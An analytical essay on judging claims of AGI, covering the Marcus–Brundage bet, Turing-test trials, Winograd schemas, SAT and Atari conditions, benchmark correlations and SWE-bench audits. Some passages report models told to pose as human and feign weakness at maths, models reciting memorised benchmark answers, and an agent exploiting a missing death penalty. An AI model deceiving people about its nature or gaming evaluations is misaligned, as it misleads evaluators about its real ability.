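Judging AI by real work doesn't require waiting for the economy to change. On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

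 The tasks range from what ordinary adults can do to the limits of the most proficient people, and the order of the list suggests this division:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
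- **The most proficient people:** write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system must manage at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery to reach eight, because the other tasks total only seven.

Several tasks also involve material that a developer can't prepare for. The film has to be one the system hasn't seen, and the game can be almost any new one, whereas Anthony named his game in 2020. Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems. They allowed some tailoring, because people don't write great screenplays without having seen a film, but suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. For eight tasks, that comes to $8 million and eighty person-weeks. A large laboratory could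 easily afford this, but it wouldn't pay for a new leading model for each task.

Narrow systems might still pass under the rules. Three or four systems could share the tasks without being "completely separate". The judges may also assess how general the successful systems are, but the terms don't specify whether Brundage would lose the bet if the judges found them too narrow.

The bet was still open in November 2026, and the judges hadn't ruled. Brundage had given odds of ten to one, which correspond to a 91% chance of winning, but in January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports secondhand that Marcus, who is betting against Brundage, thought in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met one or two of the ten criteria.

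As with Barnett's list, completing few of the tasks doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage made it unlikely that a narrow system would pass, partly by setting a standard that most people would fail.

### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, didn't cite any such list. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he told journalists people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He was more definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

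Three days later, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. That gave him a reason to make the claim whether or not it was true, so his post is weak evidence that AGI has arrived.

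The AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test either. It therefore assesses Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed, including Nilsson's and the ten tasks of the bet. The direct evidence came mostly from benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, the paper relies on results from earlier GPT models.

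The society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny. If it holds up, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof.

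Anthony's unified clause guards against a company combining the best results of several models into a record that looks general, though each model has large gaps. Even a newer model from the same company may not have all the abilities of an older one. Live Science reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

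OpenAI's charter would have been an obvious standard for Brockman to use, but a hard one to meet. In OpenAI's own results, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows, and the charter's definition also covers physical work.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, came closer to judging a model by its work. In November 2026, after giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a series of projects, he wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that it was "almost" AGI, a term he limited to intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Asked to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. It also designed and wrote a research paper that he thought was close to a real contribution. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered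 every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The model also hadn't preregistered the study, although he had asked it to.

A short-answer exam would probably miss faults like these. But Mollick's method has limits too, since he chose the projects and judged most of them himself. He also stopped the business before it had any customers, because he worried that it would take their money without giving them enough in return. He therefore couldn't tell whether the model could run a business, which was the part closest to holding down a job.

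### Whether any event could mark the arrival of AGI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this difficulty is unavoidable. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment of arrival and no such immediate effect, because no particular level of ability has special significance and new technology takes decades to spread through an economy.

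Narayanan and Kapoor find a fault in every kind of definition. If people define AGI by benchmarks, developers will build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful. If they define it by humanlike understanding, they need evidence that is very hard to observe inside a system. OpenAI's charter avoids both problems by defining AGI through its effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. They argue that we shouldn't and won't, so AI can't outperform the researcher however capable it is.

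Waiting for the effects doesn't fully solve the problem, because people change what they do. As machines take over a task, it gets cheaper, and workers move to tasks that machines can't yet do. If software does all the bookkeeping, bookkeepers may start advising clients, and bookkeeping will make up a smaller share of valuable work. The charter's "most economically valuable work" could thus keep shifting toward tasks that machines can't yet do.

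Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify an AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses or policymakers. There was at least one exception when they wrote this, because Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had declared AGI. But the two companies later stopped tying payments to AGI, which suggests that they didn't find it a useful milestone either.

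The best reply starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that an AI laboratory can use its own system as soon as it works, even though hospitals, law firms and factories are slow to adopt new technology. If that system could do most AI research, it might help to build a better successor, and progress could speed up long before the rest of the economy had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because computing power, costs and the need for real-world data would still slow research down. They admit that they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems for such a speed-up.

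They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger. That is true of both Metaculus lists, but less true of the usual definition, because AI research is one of the mental tasks that people do. A system that met that definition could do the research, and people would then disagree about how much the other bottlenecks slowed it down. A laboratory could also measure how much of its research a system does without help, and wouldn't have to wait decades for the answer. A system that can only do AI research might pass such a test without being generally intelligent, but that would hardly matter to someone worried about runaway progress, since the system could still cause it.

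## How far the four conditions have been met, and by what means

Eight months before he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, Ethan Mollick counted how many of Anthony's four conditions AI systems had already met. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he posted the count on X on 10 March 2026, citing the philosopher Stefan Schubert. By his count, GPT-3 had met the condition on Winograd questions, GPT-4 the one on the SAT and GPT-4.5 the one on the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. Blockchain.News, an aggregator, treats these claims as points for discussion rather than verified results. The evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

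### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize, whose silver medal Anthony took as his standard, ran from 1991 to 2019. In its later years, the finals had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one human by text for 25 minutes and then decided which was which. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that none did.

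With only four judges, luck matters a great deal. A program so convincing that every judge had to guess would fool at least two of them, and so win the medal, 69% of the time. A much weaker program, with a 30% chance of fooling each judge, would still win 35% of the time. One lucky final presumably wouldn't meet Anthony's condition, which includes the word "reliably".

The Loebner Prize ended after its 2019 contest, which had no judges. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". Anthony's condition can still be met because it refers to a type of test rather than the medal itself, but somebody would now have to organise such a test.

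The first contest had already shown how much the results depend on the rules. Shieber (1994), who refereed it, reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the organisers knew no program could survive open questioning, so they gave each program a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". They found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement. Computer trouble then cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

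Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation". Like ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, it turned people's sentences into questions and answered key words with stock remarks. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it replied that everybody talks about the weather, then asked why the judge needed to mention being ready for fun. Nonsense is hard to tell from whimsy, and five of the ten judges classed the program as human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a person who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one because she knew too much.

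Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules didn't allow, to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding an elegant loophole, but concluded that the contest rewarded shallow tricks. He compared it to an annual prize for human-powered flight set up in 1492. Someone with springs on his shoes would win the first year, and everyone else would then build bigger springs. Weintraub's program won again in 1992.

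In 2014, the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have forgiven its gaps in knowledge and its odd English. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the organisers also treated Turing's prediction for the year 2000, a 30% error rate after five minutes, as if it were the pass mark.

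More recent passes also relied on a persona, but the AI systems adopting it were far better at conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute tests in which an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. In some rounds, the model received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. In others, the researchers also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

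Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program, and it won 23% of its games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making it more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, so the test must depend heavily on something other than the broad ability that Turing wanted to reveal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". Still, it seems fair to give the machine a persona, because it has to pretend to be human while the human witness only has to be honest. The researchers chose the persona after trying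 five prompts on seven models, but they then tested it on new participants, so the result wasn't just the luckiest of many attempts.

The interrogators also didn't ask the kind of questions that Turing and Dennett had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. Under Shieber's later formula, a system that could handle fewer than half of all lines of questioning might have up to a 78% chance of looking good on four random ones. Passing such a short test is therefore very weak evidence that a system could handle other questions, especially since small talk isn't a random sample of topics.

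GPT-4.5's 73% is also strange because a perfect imitation should win only half of its games, as *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out. If interrogators consistently judge the machine to be the human, they can tell the two apart but are wrong about which is human. The paper concludes that such results show only that people can optimise an AI system for a very simple version of the test, at which humans do badly.

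### Longer conversations

Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a 15-minute limit and 205 new participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped people recognise ELIZA but wasn't enough for them to reliably identify the newer models.

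Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got nearly the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators questioned GPT-4-Turbo and a person for an average of 14 minutes, and 36 of them identified the machine. The researchers also ran Turing's original version of the game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games, so people at the university weren't generally good at spotting an impostor.

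Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their results give this little support, because interrogators who took longer weren't significantly more accurate. The choice of model and prompt is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and the researchers told it to pose as a student but answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences.

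A trial in Finland in May 2026 used a newer model and had a different outcome. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. To avoid writing a persona themselves, they showed the model the participants' instructions and asked it to write its own prompt. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final judgements, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

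Bergen had said that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have done both. The judges' mistaken ideas about machines also contributed a lot to its success. Judges who relied on style, particularly on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. Those who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better.

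The Finnish games were less demanding than their length suggests. Judges asked only about five questions each, and every question went to both respondents, so they couldn't press just one on a weak answer. Judges were also answering another judge's questions at the same time. The software gave the model a rough count of the words the human had written, which removed one possible clue. With 36 games, the true accuracy of such judges could be anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds.

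| Source | Time for questions | System | Machine chosen as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Dolan | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own prompt | 44%, with 8% undecided |

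None of these trials reproduced the Loebner finals. GPT-5 would win the silver medal about 81% of the time if four Loebner judges were as easy to fool as the online participants who met it. If the judges were as hard to fool as the Canterbury interrogators were with GPT-4-Turbo, the chance would be below 1%. Experienced judges with 25 minutes and no ban on trickery would probably do better than the online participants, though these trials don't show how much better. Mollick's crediting of GPT-4.5 is therefore fair if any standard three-party test counts, but doubtful if the judges must be as determined as Loebner finalists would have expected.

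### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to game. The sentences in each pair, like those about the trophy and the suitcase, differ only in a word or two that change the answer. A system that always picks the nearer noun, for example, will therefore get one right and the other wrong.

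Levesque also tried to prevent systems from relying on statistics about which words appear together. He would not have allowed a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur in the same text. He expected a system to need common sense to do better than chance without those associations.

For years this seemed right. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection, 57.1%, to 2018. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report a score of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, the second from a fine-tuned language model called RoBERTa. When Anthony opened his Metaculus question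 two months later, a system had already reached his threshold on the original questions, which may be why he asked for a more robust version.

Statistical methods worked much better than Levesque had hoped, partly because some of his questions could be answered from word associations, which he had not intended. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so the association gives away the answer. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of flaw in 37 of the 273 most widely used sentences. Other researchers also blamed lenient scoring and leaks from training data, and models' scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems.

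WinoGrande was an attempt to fix both the associations and the small size of the collection. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original pairs, could produce only about three an hour. WinoGrande instead paid many online workers to write pairs, then filtered the pairs by computer. The filter used a language model to convert each question into numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the set. It removed a question if classifiers that hadn't trained on it could usually guess the answer, because something in the wording was probably giving the answer away.

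The filter could remove clues that those classifiers found, but it couldn't make the remaining questions depend on common sense. Kocijan and colleagues write that WinoGrande's questions are often flawed and don't come close to Levesque's guidelines. Its size also created a new problem. The designers of the original challenge saw no point in training a program specifically on Winograd schemas, because they wanted to test systems that had learned to understand pronouns in general. WinoGrande supplied tens of thousands of training questions, and its makers reached 90.1% on the original collection.

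Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped to develop the challenge, wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with three others. The paper accepts that solving the schemas doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense, "let alone" intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He feared that the challenge would attract "very smart engineering types" who would find clever tricks for one narrow task instead of working on language understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

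Their evidence that common sense was still missing comes from models that predate ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what the leading models of 2026 lack. Still, it shows that scoring 90% on Winograd questions was never enough to establish the ability Levesque wanted to detect. Early systems that chose the right noun often couldn't explain their choice or even pick the correct explanation from a list. Anthony's unified clause mentions explaining an answer to a Winograd question, so this failure would have been a reason to reject them.

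### SAT mathematics

An SAT paper requires a student to read a diagram or a graph, decide which mathematics applies and carry out several steps. Blockchain.News reports that GPT-4 scored well above the 75th percentile in mathematics in March 2023, but its summary of Mollick's tally refers to "approximately 75% SAT accuracy". These measures differ because a student who answers 75% of the questions correctly may be above or below the 75th percentile, depending on how hard the exam was.

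A high score also doesn't show that GPT-4 met the condition as written, because Anthony allowed only images of the exam pages. If someone types out the questions and supplies the diagrams separately, the system doesn't have to make sense of a page. Mollick's tally, as Blockchain.News reports it, doesn't include how GPT-4 received the questions.

It doesn't address GPT-4's training data either. By fergusq's reasoning, that data very likely included most of the old exams, and such exposure could inflate a score. If a model has memorized the answers to a third of the questions and can solve only half of the rest, it will still get two-thirds of the exam right.

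These doubts matter much less for the newest models. Chen and his co-authors cited gold-medal results at olympiads, where the problems are new each year and far harder than anything in the SAT. A model that can solve those doesn't need to remember an old exam to score 600. The purpose of this condition has probably been easier to satisfy than its exact wording. The models' mathematical ability is no longer in serious doubt, but a developer who wanted to prove compliance would still have to give the model the exam as page images and account for years of training data.

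### Montezuma's Revenge

Programs usually learn to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, in which they try different actions and gradually repeat those that raise their score. Montezuma's Revenge has what researchers call sparse rewards, so a program has almost nothing to learn from at the start. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach the golden key that earns the first points.

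A program that knows nothing about ladders or keys begins by pressing buttons more or less at random. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices in a row, and the program had a one-in-four chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) observes that people don't explore this way. A person sees the key, guesses that it is worth having and plans a route.

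An Atari game runs at about 60 frames per second, so Anthony's 100-hour limit is equivalent to 21.6 million frames. DeepMind's DQN had learned to play many other Atari games well, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after training for 200 million frames, about nine times the limit. Blockchain.News describes the last condition on Mollick's tally as an old Atari game "such as Breakout or Space Invaders", and cites DQN as a breakthrough on Atari games. If the condition had been that loose, a narrow program would have met it in 2015.

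One remedy was to reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations, even if its score didn't change. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) compared DQN with and without this bonus after 50 million frames, or about 230 hours of play. DQN had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level with the bonus and two without it. Even the better version was nine rooms short after more than twice the time that Anthony allows.

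*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that went much further. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It picks a promising place, returns to it by loading a saved state of the game, and explores from there, so it doesn't have to survive the opening rooms again. It adds any new places it finds to the archive. In a second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes so that it can still follow them when the testers add randomness to the game.

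Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without any knowledge specific to the game. When the programmers added some simple knowledge of it, the average rose to 666,474. The best run completed 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million, compared with the human record of 1.2 million. In Chollet's terms, much of the difference between the two averages came from priors that the programmers supplied.

A person with a joystick can't load a saved state, and doing so isn't one of the standard controls that Anthony requires. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version that instead learns to play its way back to a chosen place. Dying carried no penalty, so this version learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to the entrance of a room more quickly. It often reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives left, and a bug in the emulator then stopped it from going on.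 The researchers solved the problem by ending each game at the first death.

Go-Explore also almost certainly played for far longer than Anthony's limit of 100 hours. The version that learned to find its own way back ran on 16 machines with 11 processors each. Even if every processor had run only one copy of the game at normal speed, together they would have reached the limit in 34 minutes. Go-Explore showed that a machine could master the game, but not that it could do so with a person's amount of practice. It also learned nothing that would help with a conversation or an exam.

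Montezuma's Revenge might now be easier for general models. Their training has already covered what keys and ladders are for, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some can learn an unfamiliar game in a modest number of moves. But ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based, whereas a player of Montezuma's Revenge has to time each jump. Because Anthony's limit is stated in game time, a developer could perhaps pause the game while a slow model computes its next move. The model's training data may also include decades of guides to the game, which would give it a map of the 24 rooms from the start. Anthony's text doesn't exclude that, although following a map would involve little of the exploration he wanted to see.

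Forecasters expected AI to learn the game soon. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks about a system that learns it in less than 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time Anthony allows. In November 2025, the question was still open, and its 62 forecasters estimated that it would happen on 29 April 2026. A condition can also remain unmet because nobody has tried very hard to meet it. Blockchain.News mentions laboratories joking about taking on the last Atari benchmark, which doesn't suggest that many were working on it.

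### Three models and a missing game

Mollick's tally credits three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so it would not describe a unified system even if every credit were sound. If different systems could share the list, RoBERTa could answer the Winograd questions, GPT-4 could take the SAT, GPT-4.5 could handle the conversation and Go-Explore could play the game, with no need to wait for a general model to learn it. Apart from the 100-hour limit and other details, the list would have been complete by 2025 without anyone building anything new.

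Mollick might reply that GPT-4.5 deserves credit for the first two conditions as well, because a later model can usually do what an earlier one did. This is likely for the pronouns and the mathematics, though someone would need to check, since newer models sometimes get worse at particular tasks. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time of the 15-minute trial, so it could hardly go on to learn the game. A developer would have to give all four tests to a current model.

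The conversation test also requires the system to hide an ability that it must show in the exam. Temtsin and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen with a single witness, the prompt told GPT-4 that it was "pretty bad at math". A model that solved an SAT problem instantly during small talk would be taken for a machine, much as Cynthia Clay was because of her knowledge of Shakespeare. Separate prompts for the two tests would probably be acceptable under the unified clause, because the same model would be following both. But passing the conversation test would then be even weaker evidence that the system could meet the other conditions.

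Mollick added that forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT. In autumn 2025, the estimate for learning the game in under 30 minutes was April 2026, while the median for the full list was October 2027, about eighteen months later. If forecasters agreed with his tally and weren't worried about the unified clause, they should have been waiting only for the game, and the two dates should have been close. The two questions may have attracted different people, and 62 forecasters is a small group. Still, the gap suggests that many forecasters didn't think the other three conditions were settled, or expected a long wait before anyone demonstrated all four in one system.

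## Whether high test scores carry over to other tasks

Anyone who treats a pass on Anthony's four conditions as evidence of AGI assumes that a model that does well on those tasks would also do well on untested ones. This is mostly a factual question, and researchers now have a good deal of data on it.

### One ability behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked models on about fifteen benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

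Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single number can capture. That number, the first component, is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into one score. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. The weights on the most important benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, so the component is close to a plain average.

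Most models have not been run on most of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from five similar models. This probably made the scores look more orderly than they are, so the figure of half may be too high.

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), applied factor analysis, a related method, to 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and attributed 85% of the variance in scores to a single factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), needed three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) to describe the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks.

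The *ADELE technical blog* says such studies disagree mainly because the population of AI systems keeps changing and because the benchmarks cover too little of what a mind can do. It also points out that people who say models have only one to three underlying abilities are often inconsistent, because they also say that models' abilities are jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at similar ones. If one number really described a model, there would be little jaggedness to explain.

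### What a correlation across models leaves open

Scores on different tests correlate across many models because developers have mostly improved models by using more computing power and more data of every kind, which raises all the scores together. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will correlate with almost any other, because the newer model is better at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary correlate among children for a similar reason, since both increase with age. But a developer could raise one score in a different way, such as by training a model for that test, without raising the others.

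Training a model for one test could raise its score on that test without improving its performance on other tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a mathematics exam and a contract law test have a correlation of 0.73 across dozens of models. A model that scores 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics should then score about 1.5 above average in law (0.73 × 2). Now suppose a developer trains an average model on practice exams until it scores 2 standard deviations above average in mathematics. If the practice teaches it nothing about contracts, it will still be average in law, and the prediction will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The correlation would hardly change, because only one model's score has changed.

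The post on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only increase that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be improved separately, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. fergusq's fine-tuned GPT-5, which can meet the conditions on the list without getting better at anything else, could exist only in the contingent world.

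The evidence for either world is thin. After the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that was small and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result, which supports the contingent world a little. Developers' spending on training data for particular industries also supports it a little, though such training might improve a model at other things too.

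Test scores are also hard to compare between models and people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to place models and human groups on one scale and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. A single scale gives each benchmark only one level of difficulty, so it can't represent this difference. The factor studies included only models, so they can't show that an ability models share is the same one people have.

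A high rank correlation between two tests also doesn't show that a model with a high score on one will score high on the other. The tests can rank models in the same order even if every model does badly on the second. Anthony's conditions set levels, such as 90% or the 75th percentile, so inferring general ability from them requires the level to carry over as well as the ranking.

### The audits of SWE-bench

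Programming has the best evidence on levels, because researchers have examined its main benchmark unusually closely. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model never sees. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the benchmark, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

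In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one problem required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

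These faults made models look worse than they were, but contamination made them look better. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of the software. The problem didn't mention this parameter, but the hidden tests required it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a third when given only the task's ID number.

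OpenAI stood to gain from retiring a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But OpenAI used its own model as an example, and the verbatim recitals are hard to explain without contamination.

Later scores suggest that memory matters even more. The faulty problems, 59.4% of 138, number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%. Claude Fable 5 had a score of 95.0% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, which reports that an outside tester confirmed the figure. With that score, it failed only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It might have guessed the required names from the style of the surrounding code, or it might have remembered them.

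OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later retracted that recommendation too. The leading score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the cases were unsolvable, and describes these as testing whether a model could guess what the maintainers intended or had memorised their work.

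The models could still code when the test changed. By October 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, had published a second version of SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on it. Some of that score could also come from memorization, because the code is still public. The audits show that the old percentages measured ability poorly, sometimes overstating it and sometimes understating it, but they don't show that the models couldn't program.

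### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Software maintainers expect more from a change than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers of three projects on SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

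On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

METR notes that the models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer gets comments and tries again. It thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening.

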